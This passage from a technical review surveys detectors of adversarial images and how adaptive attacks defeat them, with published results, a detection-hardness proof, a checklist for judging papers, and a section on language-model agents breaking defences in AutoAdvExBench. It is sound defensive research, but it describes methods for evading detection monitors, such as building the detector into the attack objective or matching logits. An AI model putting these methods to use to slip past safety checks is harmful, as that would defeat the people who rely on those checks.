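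$$v' = \epsilon v + \big(1 - e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\big)v$$

where $\epsilon = 1.15$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these neurons' values. For a neuron three standard deviations above the minimum, the default $\beta$ of 60 multiplies the value by 1.20, while a $\beta$ of 5 multiplies it by 1.60.

With the default $\beta$, Ma and Ye detected 19% of images from one patch attack, compared with 97% in the original paper. For FGSM, they detected 66% instead of 91%. They could match the published rates only by choosing $\beta$ separately for different attacks, with values from 8 to 19, but a defender doesn't know which attack to tune for.

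The original tests contained only adversarial images, so they couldn't measure false alarms. Ma and Ye ran AmI on 6,705 images from a Carlini-Wagner attack with $\beta = 5$. It flagged all 1,320 that had fooled the classifier, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the classifier still labelled correctly. Those 5,385 were failed attacks, so the rate for untouched photographs might differ. At this setting, AmI changed the label of nearly every image. Results also varied with the operating system and software framework, though Ma and Ye tested only a handful of images for this comparison.

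| Method | Access the defender needs |
|---|---|
| SHAP signatures | Activations |
| Simple leave-one-out | Scores, and thousands of queries per image |
| ML-LOO | Activations |
| Concept vectors | Activations and gradients |
| AmI | Activations, and the ability to change them |

### Telling a person what to check

One explanation-based defence needs only labels. Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense*, designed it for an insurer or lender whose applicants may lie. It treats every application as suspect and lists the answers that someone should verify. Like LIME, it fits a readable model near one input, but it concentrates on the nearest parts of the class boundary:

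1. Find 1,000 other points to which the classifier gives the opposite decision.
2. Label 100 points along the line from the application to each of them, and find where the decision changes.
3. Label more points around each of these crossings, and train a small decision tree on them.
4. List the features that matter most in the tree, and ask the applicant for proof of them.

In Renard and colleagues' example from a German credit dataset, an applicant changed his age from 47 to 46, which turned a refusal into an acceptance. In the tree, the amount of credit had an importance of 0.43, credit history 0.28 and age 0.10. Age came third, but they argue that a person would check it first because it is the easiest to falsify. They call this preliminary work and didn't measure how often the method exposes a lie. Another drawback is that it needs at least 100,000 queries per application.

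They chose credit because nobody can check in advance whether an applicant will default, whereas a person can usually see the right label for an attacked photograph. Their remedy of asking for proof of input values doesn't suit images either, since a patient can't prove the value of a pixel. Diagnosing melanoma falls between these two cases. A doctor can't always recognise one by eye, but could verify recorded facts such as the patient's age or the lesion's size if the classifier used them.

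### The formal link

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves an exact connection between the two. The paper defines an explanation of a label as a smallest set of feature values that guarantees that label, whatever the other features are, and a counterexample as a smallest set that guarantees a different label.

Suppose a classifier says "melanoma" if a lesion is large and has either a ragged border or mixed colour, and "mole" otherwise:

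| Explanations of "melanoma" | Counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Large, ragged | Small |
| Large, mixed | Smooth, even |

Every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. If one pair didn't, some lesion could match both, and the classifier would have to give it two labels. Each list can be worked out from the other. The counterexamples are the smallest consistent sets formed by reversing at least one condition from each explanation. Reversing "large" gives "small", which contradicts both explanations, and reversing "ragged" and "mixed" gives "smooth, even". This relationship is called hitting-set duality because each counterexample "hits" every explanation.

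The nearest adversarial example follows directly. For a large, ragged lesion of mixed colour, an attacker can change either the size alone or both the raggedness and the colour.

A defender therefore needs to verify only the features in a single explanation to know that the classifier would give the true record the same label. For example, if a doctor confirms that the lesion really is small, the classifier would have labelled the true record "mole" even if someone had falsified everything else. This guarantee is a stronger basis for the checks that Renard and colleagues proposed.

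The calculation doesn't show which records someone has altered. If an attacker records a large lesion as small, the explanation of "mole" is "small", just as it is for a lesion that really is small. The calculation is also impractical for most image classifiers. It needs a logical description of the whole model, which the clinic doesn't have, and it involves NP-hard problems, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated it on networks that only distinguished two digits in black-and-white images, and they let 20 pixels vary in one image and 7 in the other.

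### Fooling the classifier and the explanation together

An attacker can target the explanation as well as the label. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) searched for images that would produce both a chosen wrong label and a chosen heat map of the important pixels. They assumed full access to the classifier and the explanation method. Across two ImageNet networks and four explanation methods, 96% to 100% of the attacks fooled the classifier, and the heat maps looked like those of the original images. The attack also produced normal-looking heat maps for a competition-winning skin-lesion classifier.

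The researchers could even make the heat map highlight a random patch. They conclude that an explanation describes only part of what a classifier does, so an attacker can often control the label and the explanation separately. This finding undermines the premise of these detectors, although the experiments used heat maps rather than SHAP signatures or ML-LOO.

One method, integrated gradients, limits this freedom because its attributions add up to the change in the classifier's output. Zhang and colleagues show that if an attack raises a class's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the attributions measured from the original image must total at least 0.8 in absolute size. But an ImageNet photograph has 150,000 values, so the average could be as small as about 0.000005 per value. The defender also doesn't have the original image to measure from.

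Zhang and colleagues suggest using several explanation methods, because an image designed to look normal under one rarely looked normal under another, though an attacker could target all of them. They also suggest training the explanation method on such attacks. This made the attacked images' heat maps distinguishable again, with little effect on clean images, but they tried it with only one explanation method. At first, feature squeezing also still worked, and smoothing caught about 99% of the images. When the researchers adapted the attack to it, the detection rate fell to between 3% and 17%.

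Later attacks need less access to the classifier. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) describes single perturbations that fool a classifier on a whole class of images while keeping the explanations plausible, even when the attacker can't see inside the classifier. It also reports that training with information from explanations makes the classifier more robust.

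How convincing an explanation is depends on who reads it. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, point out that an attacker could make a classifier agree with a doctor's mistaken diagnosis, and that a supporting explanation can help persuade an expert that a wrong label is right. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack that changes the explanation but not the prediction. If a clinic used a detector that relies on explanations, this attack could trigger alarms on correctly labelled images until staff began to ignore the alarms.

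## How detectors fare against attackers who know them

A detector that catches 98% of standard attacks is catching images that were not designed to evade it. Standard attacks try only to change the classifier's label, and they leave traces. PGD images tend to get unusually confident wrong answers, while Carlini-Wagner images are usually so close to the class boundary that a little random noise often changes the label again. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that these traces make the images easy to detect, but that an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid both.

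*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified. If the defender then changes the defence, the attack has to change too. The paper also suggests scoring a set of attacks image by image. If three attacks each get 10% of images past a detector, but succeed on different images, an attacker who tries all three gets 30% through, although the average success rate is 10%.

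### Adding the detector to the attacker's objective

An adaptive version of the Carlini-Wagner attack keeps the penalty $f$ for failing to fool the classifier and adds a second penalty, $g$, for being flagged:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c\,\big(f(x+\delta) + g(x+\delta)\big), \qquad g(x') = \max\big(d(x')-\tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $d$ is the suspicion score and $\tau$ is the threshold, so $g$ is zero once the detector accepts the image. An attacker with a fixed budget can instead use PGD to maximize the classifier's loss minus the detector's score. *USAD* (2026) tests its own detector this way, giving the attacker full access to both models.

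The two penalties need similar scales. If $f$ is around 40 and $g$ around 0.01, the optimiser hardly responds to the detector, and the detector looks robust only because the attack was badly built.

A decision tree makes this harder because its output changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker can use the real tree to compute the output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For the test "pixel 412 is above 0.3", the approximation could be a curve that rises steeply from 0 to 1 around 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this works only if the original function is almost differentiable, which a deep tree may not be.

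An attacker can also estimate gradients from a model's outputs. Tramèr and colleagues did this to a network whose layers passed on only their largest activations, so that tiny changes to the input caused abrupt changes in the output. They averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. The attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%, compared with the published 50.0%. Feldsar and colleagues attacked surrogates with a particle swarm, which needed no gradients. Trees and other non-differentiable detectors therefore slow an attack but don't prevent it.

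### The ten detectors of 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test ten detectors from seven papers. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has to train a copy on different data.

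The table covers six of the ten detectors. The last column gives the average $L_2$ change that the fully informed attacker needed, with the figure for an undefended network in brackets.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial images | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | 2.26 (2.05) on MNIST |
| Separate network that reads the image | 98% accurate on MNIST | 2.31 (2.05) on MNIST |
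| Separate network that reads inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | 0.227 (0.169) on CIFAR-10 |
| Density of the last hidden layer's activations | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | 3.81 (2.05) on MNIST |
| Random dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 3.68 (2.05) on MNIST; 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the undefended figure |
| Blurring | Corrected 80% of low-confidence attacks | No increase |

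Three of the other four detectors used principal component analysis. One of these had seemed to work because the border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker can leave those pixels alone, and on CIFAR-10 there was no difference to detect. The tenth detector was the two-sample test of Grosse and colleagues. It found no significant difference between Carlini-Wagner images and clean ones on CIFAR-10, even with 10,000 images.

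Keeping the detector secret hardly helped. For the classifier with an extra class, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time, changing images by an average of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an undefended network.

Of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (2017), dropout was the only one they didn't consider completely broken. It switches off random neurons, runs the network repeatedly and flags the image if the predictions vary. The detector still caught 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack. They then averaged the loss over many copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off at random, and 98% of attacks succeeded. The changes to the CIFAR-10 images were still invisible. A clinic with only black-box access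 to a vendor's classifier couldn't use this detector, because dropout has to be applied inside the network.

### Defences that had already passed an adaptive test

By 2020, researchers had mostly accepted that a defence needs an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which came with one, and got past every one of them. Four of the thirteen could reject adversarial images. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

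| What the detector checks | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|
| Whether the logits shift when noise is added | 0% detected, compared with 71.4% in the original paper |
| Whether a generative classifier's probabilities are unusual for the class | 100% of attacks succeeded |
| Whether an adversarially trained model for the predicted class accepts the image | Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, or from 55% to 37% in a second version |
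| Whether the label survives noise but changes after a few attack steps | 0% accuracy and 0% detected |

The first two detectors failed against almost the same idea. The attacker takes a clean image $x_t$ of another class and searches for a perturbation that gives the attacked image the same logits:

$$\text{minimise } \|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

If an adversarial image's logits match those of a clean image, any test computed from the logits gives the same result for both. The attacker can also match an inner layer, which would evade a decision tree that reads that layer. The noise test still detected 10% to 17% of images when the attacker only matched logits, but none when the attacker also averaged over the noise.

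The fourth detector required an image to be stable under noise and close to a class boundary. Its developers had attacked it with a sum of four penalties, which is very hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues instead made one high-confidence adversarial image, then ran a binary search along the line between it and the original until they found an image that passed both checks.

The third detector's original test had a subtler fault, in that the attack wasted much of its perturbation budget on raising the scores of all the wrong classes when only the predicted class had to pass. The thirteen defences had been tested with the right kind of attack, but often with a poor version of it.

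### The position in late 2026

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. But testing has improved. For example, *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, uses attacks that target both the classifier and the detector in its final evaluation.

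A recent detector shows what an honest result looks like. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, start with a copy of the classifier and train it on images designed to fool the original and the copy together. The original classifier stays fixed. The suspicion score is

$$d(x) = 1 - g(x)_{C(x)}$$

where $g(x)_{C(x)}$ is the probability that the trained copy, or verifier, gives to the classifier's label. This is close to comparing a classifier with its surrogate, except that the second model is another opaque network and its training is meant to make it disagree under attack. The vendor could build it, but the clinic doesn't have the weights to copy.

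These are the results against attackers who knew the verifier, in percent:

| Dataset and attack | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives | Got past the deployed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 21.5 | 38.8 | 57.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 1.4 | 2.7 | 95.6 |
| STL-10, PGD | 29.0 | 46.9 | 51.3 |
| STL-10, Carlini-Wagner | 47.2 | 62.0 | 37.6 |

The verifier had trained on PGD, which had a budget of 8/255, but not on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which had an $L_2$ limit of 3.0. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged Carlini-Wagner images less often than clean ones. The limit was generous, since 3.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is about 14 brightness levels per pixel value. STL-10 photographs have nine times as many pixels, so the same limit allows less than 5 levels per value if the researchers kept the full size. This may explain the better result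 on STL-10.

If 1 image in 10,000 were adversarial, a 5% false positive rate would mean about 1,300 false alarms for each attack caught, even against PGD on CIFAR-10.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$. Detection therefore has only a limited advantage over classification, even though a detector doesn't have to find the correct label.

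Let $D$ be a classifier and its detector together, so that $D$ either labels an image or rejects it. $D$ is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for a clean image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and if, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, it either gives the correct label or rejects. The new classifier, $G$, has to label everything. When an image $z$ arrives, it does the following:

1. Give $z$ to $D$. If $D$ returns a label, output that label.
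2. If $D$ rejects $z$, search all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that $D$ accepts, and output its label.
3. If there isn't one, guess.

Suppose $D$ is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for $x$, and an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to make $z$. If $D$ accepts $z$, then $D$ labels it correctly, because $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and $D$ gives no wrong labels within that distance.

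If $D$ rejects $z$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ and $D$ accepts $x$. The search may find some other image $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,z) + d(z,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is now the distance between two images. So $x'$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and since $D$ accepts it, its label is correct. $G$ therefore labels $z$ correctly in every case, and its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$ is at least as high as $D$'s at $\varepsilon$.

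Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one.

The search in step 2 makes $G$ impractical. With 8-bit CIFAR-10 images and $\varepsilon/2 = 4/255$, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to check. Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every image that has a differently labelled image within $\varepsilon/2$. This requires a similar search and can also reject clean images near a decision boundary.

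### What this implies for published detectors

An impractical classifier is still useful for checking a claim. $G$ needs no more training data than $D$, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If a detector's published results imply a $G$ far better than any known robust classifier, the results are probably wrong. A rough lower limit for $G$'s robust accuracy is

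$$1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{classifier's error rate})$$

Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, treating their results on the attacks they had tested as if they held for all attacks. Twelve implied a classifier better than the best known at the time. Three of the twelve are familiar:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best robust classifier in 2021 |
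|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, $L_2$ of 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ of 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $L_2$ of 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the surrogate detectors. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector of Feldsar and colleagues caught every PGD image at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or about 26/255, with roughly 5% false positives. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was 44% accurate at half that perturbation size, 13/255. If the detection rate held against every attack, it would imply a large advance in robust classification, unless their network got more than half of clean images wrong. Many images escaped detection in their own adaptive test, which suggests that the rate does not hold against attackers who know the detector.

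A detector can pass this check and still fail. The noise test on logits was one of the two detectors whose results looked plausible, with an implied accuracy of 66% against a best of 79%. But an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

The theorem also doesn't rule out useful detectors. The factor of two means that a detector could in principle handle perturbations twice as large as a classifier can. Nobody has found an efficient version of the construction, so a practical detector might exist without an equally practical classifier. The result concerns whether a damaging image exists within the perturbation budget, but an attacker who has few queries or can't see the detector may be unable to find it. The proof assumes a detector that evaluates one image at a time, so it doesn't cover detectors that monitor a sequence of queries.

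### Certified detection and the option to abstain

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can succeed on a given image, so the guarantee also covers future attacks within that budget. Tramèr compared the best certified classifier with a new certified detector on CIFAR-10, and the results closely matched the theorem. The detector had a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and the classifier had 39% at 4/255. With both budgets doubled, the detector had 32% at 16/255 and the classifier had 33% at 8/255.

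These numbers are from 2021, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that certification by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, still requires a lot of computation. It also usually guarantees the result only against perturbations smaller than ones that people already can't see. The guarantee therefore often doesn't cover the attacks that a clinic would worry about.

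Selective classification is a related idea in which the classifier may decline to answer. Its two measures are coverage, the share of images it answers, and the error rate on those answers. The verifier from *Learning to Verify* had about 94.5% coverage on clean CIFAR-10 images. It accepted 57% of images from the adaptive PGD attack, and all of those answers were wrong. Abstaining helps with naturally ambiguous images, but an attacker can search for images on which the classifier won't abstain.

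### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences properly, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. Language models can now write such attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this, using 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A language-model agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It counts as breaking the defence if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

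The agent that did best at first used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked in four stages. It got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, made 22 of them differentiable, got a working FGSM attack on 13 and broke 11, or 21% of the total. Non-differentiable parts therefore stopped some of these agents, just as they slow human attackers. Old software was another obstacle, since no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

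The newest published scores are in the conference version from July 2025:

| Agent | Real defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents together | 37% | 87% |

In that version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) conclude that real research code is much harder to attack than tidy exercises. But the scores are more than a year old, and agents have since become far better at long programming tasks, so current agents would probably break many more defenses.

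### The case for an imperfect detector

Most of these experiments assume an attacker who has the weights, understands the detector and can spend hours on one image. Someone trying to fool the clinic's classifier may have only a downloaded attack program and a customer account. The detection rates for standard attacks are a reasonable guide to how well a detector would catch that person, if the program's attacks resemble those tested.

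A detector can also make an attack harder without stopping it. If it catches each attempt with 90% probability, independently of the others, an attacker needs ten attempts on average, nine of which are caught. If the attacker loses a $5 account each time, the attack costs $45 more, which may be enough to protect an ordinary service but not one that decides insurance claims. Dropout forced attackers to make larger changes, and Feldsar and colleagues' label comparison still caught about 70% of images from an attacker who had to guess the surrogates.

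A detector may add little to the cost of an attack. Evading Blacklight usually added less than a dollar, and the first AutoAdvExBench agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Once a working attack is published, other attackers can reuse it for almost nothing. A detector is easiest to justify when it is cheap to run, has few false alarms and doesn't lead anyone to drop other checks, such as a doctor's second look.

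### A checklist for judging a detection paper

- Check that the defender would have the access to the classifier that the detector needs.
- Look for an attack that includes the detector in its objective. Attacks on earlier defences don't count, even if they were adaptive at the time.
- See whether the adaptive attack is any good. It should get stronger with more steps and more restarts, and an unlimited budget should let it succeed almost every time. If it doesn't, the attack is probably broken.
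- If the detector is a tree or has random parts, check that the attackers used a smooth approximation or a gradient-free search, and averaged over the randomness.
- Find the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% or lower, not just the overall accuracy.
- Check how the researchers chose the threshold. They should have used clean images, not the attack they were about to test.
- Look for results on colour photographs. Several detectors that worked on MNIST failed on CIFAR-10.
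- Compare the perturbation budget with the usual one, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and look for a test with a second norm.
- Add up the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's error rate, and subtract the total from 1. If the result is far above the best robust classifier at half the budget, expect a stronger attack to break the detector.
- Make sure that the code is public. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten detectors before they could test them.
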